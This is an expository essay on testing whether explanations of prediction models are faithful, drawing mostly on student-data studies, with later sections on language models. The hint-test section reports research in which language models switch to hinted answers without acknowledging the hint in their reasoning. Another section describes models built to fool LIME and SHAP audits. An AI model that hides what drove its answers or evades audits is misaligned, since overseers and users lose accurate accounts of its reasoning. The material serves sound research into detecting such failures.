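When two explainers name different features, a researcher can test the explanations by removing those features and seeing how the prediction changes. If a model flagged a student because of poor attendance, removing the attendance figure should change the prediction more than removing a feature the model hardly uses. This test doesn't require a teacher to judge the explanation or a second explainer to agree with it. The researcher can either blank out a feature and rerun the same model, or delete it from the data and train a new model, and the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

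### Deleting features at prediction time

The cheaper way keeps the model fixed. Write s(x) for the score that the model gives to its own prediction for a student with record x, and R for the features that the explanation names. Two common measures are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R).

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the features that mattered should lower the score a lot. Its sufficiency should be close to zero, because those features alone should nearly support the prediction. (A low sufficiency value is therefore good, which is confusing.)

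Suppose a model starts every student at a 0.1 probability of passing, adds 0.3 for a good quiz average, and adds 0.5 if the student has done both the homework and the lab. A student with all three gets 0.9. Two explanations each name one feature:

| Feature named | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
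| Quiz average | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Homework ranks higher as an explanation on comprehensiveness but lower on sufficiency, because it contributes a lot only when combined with the lab. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the two measures can reverse each other's rankings. They argue that the setting must justify the choice between such measures, which is not a neutral technical decision. For example, a student who wants to know which omission would have hurt her most needs comprehensiveness, while a teacher looking for one fact that supports the prediction by itself needs sufficiency.

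Passing a deletion test is also much weaker than being a sufficient reason in the exact sense. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) proves that every sufficient explanation survives deletion, but so does an explanation that lists the whole input. Researchers can rule out that trivial explanation by comparing explanations of the same length. Even then, surviving deletion guarantees nothing about students other than the one tested.

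Choosing a replacement for a deleted value is the harder problem, as it is with feature attributions. If setting attendance to zero changes a prediction, attendance may have mattered, or the training data may have included no student with excellent quiz results who never came to class.

### Why researchers retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with a constant value. A network trained on intact photographs classified 76.68% of intact test images correctly, but only 0.5% of damaged ones. A new network trained on damaged photographs classified 63.53% of damaged test images correctly. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the first network's accuracy fell mainly because the inputs were unfamiliar.

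In the remove-and-retrain test, the researcher ranks the features with an explainer, removes the top-ranked ones from both the training and test data, trains a new model from scratch and measures how much accuracy drops. A larger drop counts in favour of the ranking. Removing the same number of features at random provides the baseline. Several popular explainers for image networks, including integrated gradients, did no better than random removal.

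### Thirteen features from a tutoring platform

Padi and colleagues applied the test to knowledge tracing. Their 2012 dataset has 2,568,649 answers by 18,022 students on 265 skills, and their 2009 dataset has 241,212 answers by 2,062 students on 107 skills. Both come from ASSISTments, so they are not independent evidence about other platforms. The 13 features cover five themes: the difficulty of the problem and the skill, the student's earlier accuracy and practice, response times, gaps between exercises, and the position in the session or sequence. An XGBoost model of up to 300 trees reached an AUC of 0.777 on the 2012 data and 0.786 on the 2009 data.

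TreeSHAP's overall ranking of the features hardly changed between runs. With the path-dependent option, the average correlation between rankings from different splits of the students was 1.000 on the 2012 data and 0.994 on the 2009 data. With the interventional option, it was 0.992 and 0.996. These correlations are weaker evidence of stability than they appear, because each split assigned 70% of the students to training, so any two training sets shared about 70% of their members. The program also shuffled the students using the sum of the run number (0 to 4) and the seed (0 to 2), so the 15 runs contained only seven different splits. Padi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the stability of explanations for individual students.

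The removal test ranked the features on one group of students and measured the loss on another. It compared TreeSHAP with split gain, permutation importance and ten random draws. Each cell gives the AUC after retraining, first for the 2012 data and then for the 2009 data. A lower AUC indicates a better ranking.

| Features removed | TreeSHAP | Split gain | Permutation | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
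| 1 | 0.733 / 0.763 | 0.733 / 0.784 | 0.733 / 0.763 | 0.767 / 0.780 |
| 2 | 0.724 / 0.757 | 0.724 / 0.776 | 0.724 / 0.748 | 0.766 / 0.777 |
| 3 | 0.715 / 0.739 | 0.712 / 0.750 | 0.711 / 0.739 | 0.757 / 0.772 |
| 5 | 0.647 / 0.693 | 0.647 / 0.693 | 0.668 / 0.705 | 0.750 / 0.762 |
| 7 | 0.632 / 0.627 | 0.632 / 0.633 | 0.586 / 0.630 | 0.708 / 0.730 |
| 9 | 0.568 / 0.594 | 0.596 / 0.594 | 0.568 / 0.598 | 0.688 / 0.710 |

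Removing the features TreeSHAP ranked highest lowered the AUC more than removing random features in every row of the table. On the 2012 data, removing its top five features lowered the AUC from 0.777 to 0.647, compared with 0.750 for five random features. Split gain, a by-product of training that involves no Shapley values, did equally well on the same data. Across the 12 comparisons, TreeSHAP's ranking produced the lowest or joint lowest AUC nine times, permutation importance's eight times and split gain's five times. Padi and colleagues seem right to conclude that any reasonable ranking passes this test and that TreeSHAP is not uniquely faithful.

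The drop in performance after each further removal also shows how much the features overlap. On the 2012 data, removing problem difficulty lowered performance by 0.044. Also removing the student's accuracy on the skill lowered it by only another 0.009, as did removing overall accuracy. Removing the next two features, accuracy over the last ten answers and the current response time, lowered it by 0.068. Removing response time alone lowers it by only 0.006, so most of that drop probably came from removing the last of the three accuracy measures. As long as one of them remained, a new model could use it in place of the others. So the original model probably relied on accuracy on the skill more than the small drop suggests.

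They also removed whole themes. Removing difficulty (two features) lowered performance by 0.056 on the 2012 data and 0.041 on the 2009 data. Removing earlier accuracy and practice (four features) lowered it by 0.044 and 0.036, and removing any one of the other three themes lowered it by 0.013 or less.

### Two label leaks

An earlier version of the study reached quite different conclusions about the 2009 data because the model's input sometimes included the answer it was supposed to predict. The original file records an exercise that involves two skills as two rows, both with the same answer. When the model predicted the second row, the first row counted as part of the student's history, so the history contained the answer. Of 459,208 rows with a skill label, 176,103 were copies of this kind. On those copies, accuracy over the last ten answers, used alone, predicted the current answer with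 an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.674 on first appearances.

When Padi and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with one row per exercise, the average size of the SHAP score for recent accuracy fell from 1.384 to 0.213, and the feature dropped from first place to fifth. They had originally grouped this feature under "recency and spacing". Removing that theme lowered AUC by 0.080 before the correction and by 0.005 after it. They withdrew the earlier version's finding that spacing dominated the 2009 data but not the 2012 data, along with the advice about spaced review they had drawn from it.

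The second leak came from how they encoded the difficulty of a skill. They gave each row the average result on that skill, leaving out the row's own answer to avoid a leak. Suppose students gave 100 answers on a skill and 70 were right. A row with a right answer then gets 69/99, or 0.697, and a row with a wrong answer gets 70/99, or 0.707. A tree can separate the two with a single split and so recover the answer. This works perfectly in training but fails on new students, for whom the AUC fell from about 0.77 to about 0.63, while skill difficulty rose to 36% of all SHAP importance. They fixed this by dividing the training rows into five groups and computing each row's average from the other four.

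SHAP's ranking failed the removal test before this second correction and passed it afterwards, which Padi and colleagues regard as demonstrating the test's value. The test is certainly valuable for finding faults in data, but it seems to have given the wrong answer about faithfulness. The faulty model did depend heavily on skill difficulty, as SHAP indicated. The ranking presumably failed because deleting this misleading feature helped the new model instead of harming it. Similarly, the high score for recent accuracy in the duplicated data was probably a faithful explanation of a model that had learned to exploit the duplicates, and correcting the data changed the explanations because it changed the model.

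### Trees and networks with the same information

The earlier version also claimed that XGBoost beat neural networks by 7.7 to 9.7 percentage points of AUC. This comparison was unfair because the networks received only the skill and correctness of each past answer, and sometimes the identity of the problem, while XGBoost also received response times, gaps and difficulty. Padi and colleagues repeated the comparison with matched information. DKT is the recurrent network for knowledge tracing on which Responsible-DKT is based.

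| Model | Information | AUC, 2012 | AUC, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | Skills and past answers | 0.700 | 0.720 |
| XGBoost | Derived from skills and past answers | 0.697 | 0.717 |
| DKT | All 13 features added | 0.708 | 0.723 |
| Logistic regression | All 13 features | 0.756 | 0.754 |
| XGBoost | All 13 features | 0.777 | 0.786 |

With the same limited information, XGBoost and the network performed almost equally well. The researchers attributed the original gap to the difference in information rather than the type of model, and withdrew the claim of superiority. The other half of the comparison is less clear, because the network gained little from the extra features. The researchers did not tune it, and they added the features to its representation of each step in the simplest possible way. If the features at each step described only the exercise just completed, the network would not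 have received the difficulty of the next one, which is XGBoost's most important input.

One of XGBoost's inputs, the time taken on the current exercise, is not available until the student has answered. Without it, the AUC falls to 0.771 and 0.775, so a tutoring program that needs predictions in advance would lose little predictive performance.

Logistic regression deserves more attention than the study gives it, because anyone can inspect its weighted sum and it came within 0.021 of XGBoost on the 2012 data and 0.032 on the 2009 data. The study included no single decision tree or rule list, and it does not describe XGBoost as interpretable. The study is therefore evidence that named features make explanations easier to test, but not that readable rules explain better than networks. Since Padi and colleagues abandoned the planned comparison with the networks' own explanations, the removal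 results concern only the tree-based models.

### Retraining creates a new model

A more basic objection to every result in the removal table is that the AUC after removal comes from a retrained model, not the original model that the explanation describes. The earlier example model uses only x1 and ignores its exact copy, x2. When x1 is removed, the retrained model learns to use x2 and its AUC doesn't fall. By this test x1 appears unimportant, although it was the only feature the original model used.

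The test can even score a wrong explanation above a right one. Suppose the original model uses attendance (x1) more than quiz average (x3) and ignores x2, the copy of attendance. A model with both attendance and quiz information has an AUC of 0.80, one with attendance alone has 0.75, and one with quizzes alone has 0.60.

| Ranking | AUC after removing one | AUC after removing two |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful: x1, x3, x2 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
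| Unfaithful: x1, x2, x3 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The unfaithful ranking does better on this test because it removes both versions of attendance together. The test measures how much of the removed features' information about the outcome a newly trained model of the same kind cannot recover from the remaining features. That amount depends directly on the data and the learning method, and only indirectly on the model that made the predictions.

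Printed rules also score badly on this test. Suppose a school uses the attendance rule, one of the two equally accurate rules described earlier. Its explanation, "low attendance", is completely faithful. If we delete attendance and learn a new rule, we get the login rule, which is just as accurate. Because accuracy doesn't fall, the test would rate the rule's own text no higher than an explanation that names a useless feature.

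Hooker and colleagues were aware of this problem. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs very likely informed the original model, but if it does not fall, other inputs may simply carry the same information. For models that select features, they recommend first removing the inputs the model is known to ignore. This would solve the example above, because x2 would be gone before the test began. It would also help with a short rule list or a small tree, but less with XGBoost, where 300 trees probably use every feature at least once.

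One of their demonstrations shows how easily facts about data get confused with facts about a model. They generated 16 features, only four of which contained information about the outcome, and tested a ranking that put the other 12 first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which they treat as an error of the older procedure. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until the informative features were removed. But all 16 features shared a source of noise, and a least-squares model like theirs gives weight to the uninformative features to subtract that noise. The original model therefore did use those features, and the quick fall accurately reflected its behaviour.

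Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a feature ranking can score higher on this test after losing all its information about the model. In their example, the outcome equals the first of two features and the second is irrelevant. An explainer names whichever feature the model treats as important, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. Replacing the explainer's output with a fixed answer that always names the first feature improves the score, even though the answer no longer depends on the model.

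They found the same effect in image networks. Blurring the explainers' maps of important pixels cannot add information about the network, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The pixels that a blurred map ranks highest form solid patches, and once these are removed, a new network cannot fill them in from neighbouring pixels. Deleting a random rectangle that covered half of each bird photograph reduced accuracy after retraining to 28%, while deleting half of the pixels at random left it at 71%. In student data, a group of correlated features, such as the three accuracy measures, is equivalent to a patch. A ranking that lists them next to each other will do well whether or not the model used all three.

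*GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining image classifiers, similarly concludes that scores from retrained models measure how well a method finds the key features of a dataset more than how well it explains a particular model. Shanklin and colleagues exclude the procedure from their framework for evaluating a fixed model because it changes the model.

Deletion at prediction time handles the copied feature correctly, because changing x1 changes the original model's output and changing x2 does not. However, it again creates an impossible record in which x1 and x2 differ. With only 13 named features, researchers can run both tests and see where the results differ. Padi and colleagues already had most of what they needed, because permutation importance tests one feature at a time at prediction time. They used it only as a rival ranking, but comparing TreeSHAP's ranking with it directly would have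 provided a test on the original XGBoost model.

### Deleting past answers from knowledge-tracing networks

Researchers who explain knowledge-tracing networks have mostly removed answers from the input without retraining the network. This approach suits sequences of answers better than tables, because the network accepts sequences of different lengths, so a removed answer doesn't need a replacement value.

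Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Knowledge Tracing*, ran the first of these tests, using layer-wise relevance propagation on a DKT network trained on the 2009 ASSISTments data. In their worked example, the network predicts that a student has a 0.746 probability of answering a subtraction question correctly. The student's last two answers, both correct answers on subtraction, get relevance scores of 0.50 and 0.58. An earlier wrong answer on subtraction gets −0.20, and two answers about the area of rectangles get −0.05 and 0.09. The scores for all seven answers add up to 1.24 instead of 0.746 because this version of the method assigns no relevance to the constant terms in the network's formulas.

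They then took 48,673 sequences of 15 answers and had the network predict the last answer from the first 14. It was right in 34,311 cases. From these 34,311 sequences they deleted the answers that most supported the prediction, one after another, and the accuracy fell substantially. When they did the same with sequences the network had got wrong, the accuracy rose. Because the network started out right on every sequence in the first group and wrong on every sequence in the second, the change in accuracy in each group is the share of predictions that the deletions reversed. The test therefore measures the network's own behaviour, as a test of faithfulness should.

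The same group reported clearer figures in a later paper, *An Efficient and Generic Method for Interpreting Deep Learning based Knowledge Tracing* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023). They scored past answers in five types of network by multiplying each input by its gradient. Deleting the five highest-scoring answers out of 14 reduced DKT's accuracy from 100% to about 57%, while deleting five at random reduced it to about 95%. Accuracy for the other four networks was between 65% and 71% after the targeted deletions.

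The difference from random deletion is large, but random deletion is a weak baseline. When a network predicts success, nearly all the answers with high relevance are correct. Suppose a student has ten correct and four wrong answers. Deleting five correct answers leaves five correct out of nine, or 56%, while deleting five at random leaves about 6.4 out of nine, or 71%. The first deletion will change the prediction of any network that uses the student's success rate more than the second, so an explainer that merely labelled correct answers "positive" and wrong answers "negative" would also beat random deletion. *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing* (2021) reports signs that correctness affects DKT's predictions more than the identity of the skill does. A fairer baseline would delete correct answers at random when the network predicts success, and wrong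 answers at random when it predicts failure.

The group also measures consistency, which is how often correct answers get positive relevance and wrong answers get negative relevance. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Large Dataset Matter?* that nearly 80% of the ASSISTments sequences were at least 90% consistent. Consistency measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a network may have learned to treat some correct answers as a bad sign, and a faithful explanation would then give those answers negative relevance.

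The duplicated rows may have affected these results as well. The 2020 and 2023 studies removed repeated data but kept 325,637 records, about 42,500 more than the 283,105 distinct exercises Padi and colleagues counted in that year's file, so some copies probably remained. If a copy of the target exercise was among the 14 inputs, it contained the answer, and deleting it would have changed the prediction for a reason unrelated to learning.

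In the 2021 comparison, targeted deletions changed fewer predictions on EdNet, a much larger dataset from a Korean tutoring service, than on ASSISTments. They also changed fewer in sequences of 200 answers than in sequences of 15. Lu and colleagues interpret this as a decline in the method's effectiveness, but it may instead reflect how the network works. Deleting five answers removes 36% of a history of 14 but only 2.5% of a history of 199, so the predictions of a network that draws on the whole history should change less, even if the explanation is perfect.

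The EdNet network also predicted poorly. *Interpreting Deep Knowledge Tracing Model on EdNet Dataset* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reports that it predicted 796,969 of 1,182,824 final answers correctly, or 67.4%. The published counts imply that students got 66.0% of those answers right, so always predicting success would have been almost as accurate. A network that nearly always predicts success will often keep doing so whatever is deleted, so it is hard to test its explanations by counting reversed predictions. Measuring the change in predicted probability would be more sensitive.

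The 2023 study includes a test similar to a sufficiency test. All five networks gave the highest relevance to recent answers on the same skill and the lowest to distant answers on other skills. Wang and colleagues removed these distant answers, which made up 27% of one dataset and 37% of the other, and the networks' accuracy stayed about the same. One network scored 0.734 both before and after. This suggests that the removed answers add little useful information. It does not quite show that the networks do not use them, because individual predictions can change while accuracy stays the same. Wang and colleagues could have checked this by counting the predictions that changed.

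*Extended LSTMs for Knowledge Tracing* (Wang, Lu and Chen, 2025) applied three explainers, including Deep SHAP, to a newer recurrent network. For all three, deleting the highest-ranked answers, up to eight of the 14, had a larger effect than deleting answers at random. None of these studies ran the same test on a readable model such as Bayesian knowledge tracing. Their results show that the scores contain some information about the networks, but not whether explanations of networks are less faithful than explanations of simpler models.

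### Scoring SHAP and LIME by perturbation

A few studies apply such measures to a conventional and a neural model of the same students. In *Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Learning Analytics*, a 2024 workshop paper, Li, Li and colleagues used SHAP and LIME to explain a logistic regression and a neural network, using data on the 467 programming students whom Hsu and Lu also studied. They slightly altered the features that an explainer ranked as important, recorded how far the predicted probability moved, and then did the same with the features it ranked as unimportant. If the explanation is faithful, the probability should move a lot in the first case and only a little in the second.

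| Model | Explainer | Change, important features | Change, unimportant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | SHAP | 0.0072 | 0.0036 |
| Logistic regression | LIME | 0.0081 | 0.0043 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.0133 | 0.0023 |
| Neural network | LIME | 0.0135 | 0.0026 |

Li and colleagues conclude that LIME explains the logistic regression better and SHAP explains the network better. These figures do not support preferring a different explainer for each model. For both models, LIME is slightly ahead on important features and SHAP on unimportant ones, and the explainers always differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The conclusion must rest on their other measures, which include stability and agreement with the regression's own coefficients. LIME was more stable for the regression, and SHAP was more stable for the network. On agreement with the coefficients, LIME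 scored 0.97 and SHAP 0.70. That comparison is unfair to SHAP because its scores for a linear model also depend on the student's distance from the average, so they need not rank features as the coefficients do.

Important features moved the network's prediction five or six times as much as unimportant ones, but moved the regression's only about twice as much. This difference does not mean the network's explanations are more faithful, because a model that relies on a few features will show a larger contrast than one that spreads its reliance evenly, even if both explanations are exactly right. The two models were also barely better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.61 and 0.59.

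Gunasekara and Saarela (2025), in *Explainable AI in Education*, compared a decision tree with a neural network on Open University data, using 14 features to predict who would pass. They measured stability by adding random noise to a student's record and comparing the explanations before and after. They report that the network was more accurate than the tree and its explanations more stable, especially with LIME, and that LIME and SHAP had high fidelity to the network. The tree's lower stability is weak evidence against it, because faithful explanations of a tree must change when a feature crosses one of its thresholds.

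They give the tree a fidelity of 100% because its explanation comes directly from the model. This is true of the tree as a whole, but it fixes the tree's score before the experiment begins. Either model could fail a deletion test, because the test would also detect redundant facts on a tree's printed path, such as the missing homework in the earlier example.

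## Tests in which the right explanation is known

In deletion tests and comparisons between explainers, nobody knows what the model really used. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the model by hand, planting a feature that it has to use, or altering it in a known way. If the explanation then leaves out the planted feature, it is wrong, even if a teacher finds it plausible or a second explainer produces the same one.

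The right explanation must describe the model, not just the data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, points out that a network may recognise birds partly by their background, so an outline of the bird may not be the right explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025) raises the same problem for generated data. The formula that generated the outcomes is a reliable answer only for a handcrafted model, because a trained model may have learned something else. For example, if the formula uses only attendance, but attendance and logins nearly always agree, a network may learn to rely on logins, and an explanation that names logins would then be correct.

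When a classifier is made of readable rules, anyone can look up the right explanation for a prediction. In 2021, Riccardo Guidotti wrote such classifiers and tested explainers on them. This kind of test suits only explainers that work from inputs and outputs, however, and it can't show how they behave on a trained network.

### Data from a known formula

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, generated records with three inputs between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if

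0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

They trained a small network on these records until its precision and recall reached 98%. They then took the right answer from the network, not from the formula, by lowering each input in turn by 0.01 and recording how far the output fell. To measure how similar an explainer's scores were to the right answer, they expressed both as shares of a total and added up the smaller share for each input, so a perfect match gives 1.

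| Explainer | Average similarity to the right answer |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE | 0.784 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.560 |

LORE derives local rules from altered copies of a record, and DeepLIFT is the method on which DeepSHAP builds.

The gradient's near-perfect score is almost guaranteed, because this benchmark defines importance by the effect of a very small change, which is what a gradient measures. Suppose the network has learned the formula and a student has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = x₃ = 0.7. The sum is 0.83, so the prediction is 1. The curve is flat at x₁ = 1, so lowering x₁ by 0.01 hardly changes the sum, and x₁ gets about 2% of the importance. Yet setting x₁ to zero would cut the sum to 0.33 and reverse the prediction, while setting either of the others to zero would not. An explainer that measured the effect of setting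 inputs to zero would rank x₁ first and would score lower on this benchmark as a result.

Scores on this scale can also look better than they are. For a student with three equal inputs, the right shares are 57%, 29% and 14%, and an explainer that always gave each input a third would score 0.76. Four of the six explainers averaged less than that, so reporting this baseline would have improved the study.

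*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses 20 features, 15 of which are pure noise in two of its datasets. For its linear data, the correct explanation is each feature's weight times the feature's difference from its average, which is also the interventional Shapley value of a linear model. SHAP should therefore do well on this benchmark for the same reason that the gradient does well on the other. For the nonlinear data, the correct explanation multiplies inputs by gradients, as does the explainer the paper proposes. Both explanations come from the formula behind the data rather than from the trained network, and the network for the linear data was right only 92.1% of the time.

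Such rankings depend a lot on the set-up. *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (2021) tested SHAP and LIME on generated strings of symbols and found SHAP 26% better on average, but the two are close in the 2026 table.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also turned the outlines of artificial birds into sequences of up to 1,251 numbers, and determined the right explanation by removing a wing or a beak. The similarity between KernelSHAP's explanations and the right ones was 0.007. For RISE, which masks whole stretches at random, it was 0.522. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that KernelSHAP failed because it scored every number separately, and perhaps because they gave it too small a background sample. A student's clickstream with 420 weekly inputs is probably closer to this case than to the one with three inputs.

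### Planted shortcuts

A researcher can plant a shortcut by adding a field that strongly predicts the outcome. For example, a school could add a meaningless "form colour" to its records and set it to blue for 95% of the students who failed and 5% of those who passed. Any accurate model will probably use the colour, but the researcher still has to check by changing only the colour and counting how many predictions change. If 400 of 500 change, a good explanation should name the colour for those 400 students. The test should also score the explanations for the other 100, because otherwise an explainer that always named the colour would score perfectly.

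The duplicated rows in the ASSISTments data accidentally created a shortcut of this kind, because they let a student's recent accuracy reveal the answer. TreeSHAP ranked recent accuracy first until Padi and colleagues merged the rows, so it seems to have found the shortcut. This is weaker evidence than a planned test would give, because nobody changed recent accuracy on its own to see which predictions depended on it, or tested another explainer on the same shortcut.

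### Networks with random weights

Sarpong and Commey describe two checks that Adebayo and co-workers proposed in 2018. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, which erases what it learned, and the other trains the network on shuffled outcomes. If an explanation barely changes in either case, it can't be describing what the original network learned. Guided backpropagation, then a popular explainer for image networks, failed the first check. A faithful explainer must pass both checks, but passing doesn't prove that an explainer is faithful, since one that produced random scores would pass easily.

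Recent explainers still fail such tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network, but the explanations from SplitLRP, a form of relevance propagation, barely changed (the rank correlation between those before and after was about 1.00). The paper attributes this to the method's separation of positive and negative weights, which makes its gradients explode.

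The result of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a network for medical images that produces its own map of important regions. After randomisation, the new map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the old one, which suggests failure, but the overlap between their top tenths of regions was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine was high because both maps are smooth and contain no negative values. Integrated gradients had a much lower cosine similarity of 0.628.

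*Playing the network backward* (2026) compared the routes its method traces through a network, and the resulting maps, before and after randomisation. The routes became as different as those of two unrelated networks, yet some maps kept their structure. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare such cases to a study in which a brain scanner appeared to detect social emotions in a dead fish. They want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives, as in statistics.

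Randomising weights can't be applied to a rule list, but outcomes can be shuffled for any kind of model. A list learned from shuffled outcomes would still consist of neat rules about attendance and motivation. The printed list would be a perfectly faithful explanation of its predictions, and a teacher might well find the rules convincing. This check would have been useful for the Estonian rule lists, because some of their rules look like accidents of the data.

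### Models built to mislead

Slack and colleagues showed that a developer can fool LIME and SHAP. Both explainers run the model on altered records, many of which look artificial, so the developer can train a detector to recognise them. The finished model uses a sensitive feature for real people and a harmless one for records the detector identifies as artificial.

Suppose a school's model uses a detector to judge whether a student record is real. The model flags boys if the record looks real and students with low attendance if it doesn't. LIME makes 1,000 altered copies of a boy's record, and the detector identifies 980 of them as fake. The formula that LIME fits will then depend almost entirely on attendance, even though the model flagged the boy because of his gender. An auditor could catch this by changing only his gender, because the altered record would usually still look real and the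 flag would disappear.

This is a good argument for readable rules, because anyone who read a list that began with "if the record looks artificial" would see the trick. The argument is weaker for accidental unfaithfulness, because few models contain such a detector. But the case shows that an explainer can work on every benchmark model built without intent to deceive and still fail in an audit, where the developer may have a reason to hide something.

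### SHAP scores and interventions inside a language model

A language model has no named inputs such as attendance, so researchers try to extract features from its internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this activity as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Some of the numbers correspond to a recognisable topic or tone. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied an autoencoder with 32,768 features to one layer of GPT-2 Small, an old and very small language model. They trained two classifiers, a weighted sum and a small neural network, to tell from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score the features. Then they increased the values of features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the likelihood of it predicting "wonderful" rather than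 "awful".

Across 116 features, the rank correlation between the size of the SHAP score and the size of the shift was 0.256 for the weighted sum and 0.279 for the small network. At a correlation of 0.279, the feature with the larger score in a random pair has the larger shift about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the direction of the shift, the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, neither distinguishable from zero, so the average score did not help predict whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful".

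For the small network, SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed much better with each other, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between explainers is not evidence of faithfulness. That seems right, and it supports the same caution about student models.

SHAP may have explained the classifiers well despite the low correlations, because it scored the features' contributions to the classifiers, whereas the interventions changed GPT-2. A classifier can rely on a feature that is common in positive reviews but has no influence on GPT-2's next word. The study therefore partly tests whether a classifier can stand in for the language model, and the results suggest that it can't.

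Xie and Al-Moubayed also report that scores for single sentences beat averaged scores on the direction of the effect. For the small network, with inactive features left out, the correlation was 0.094 for single-sentence scores and −0.438 for averaged scores. The single-sentence scores did better mainly because the averaged scores tended to get the direction wrong, and a correlation of 0.094 is still close to useless. The averaged scores did better on the size of the effect, at 0.371 against 0.077.

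Their last experiment comes closest to a test with a known answer. In 100 pairs of sentences, they either added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence or deleted the only emotional word from a sentence. They then tested whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features that had changed. The AUC was 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that the deleted word's features are no longer active, if the scores describe the edited sentence. Even the known answer was uncertain, because GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in only 70% of additions and 77% of deletions.

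Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models' mechanisms fully, but now focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety within 18 months.

### Hint tests on language models

Large language models can write their own explanations, usually as reasoning before the answer. A hint test uses a planted shortcut to check these explanations. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

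Yanda Chen and co-workers at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The five text-based kinds led the models to switch to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

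| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data field contains it | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key contains it | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The number of parameters a model uses at a time explained almost none of this variation.

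These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, compared with 39% in 2025, and Young thinks more explicit hints are part of the reason.

Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. Young's sixth hint only moved the wrong option to first place, and the models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3%. If about as many answers changed by chance under the "you chose this before" hint, they would make up more than a quarter of its 650 cases. Reasoning that left out the hint would be accurate in those cases, so the true rate may be higher than 35.5%. Asking each question twice without a hint would have shown how often answers change by chance.

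A rough keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young believes that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one option, so many final answers may have contained no explanation. Either way, a student who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

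*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to reconsider option C and find an argument for it, and that argument might then produce the answer. The reasoning would be incomplete but not false. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a fabrication, but a student still couldn't tell from the reasoning whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

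The results may not hold for the newest models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less written reasoning to check in a hint test.

### Marking essays and lessons

A hint test would be easy to adapt to marking. A researcher could have a language model mark 200 essays, each with and without a note saying "the class teacher gave this a low mark". If the note lowered the mark for 60 essays and the model mentioned the note in its feedback on 15 of them, the acknowledgement rate would be 25%. Marking every essay twice without the note would show how often marks change by chance.

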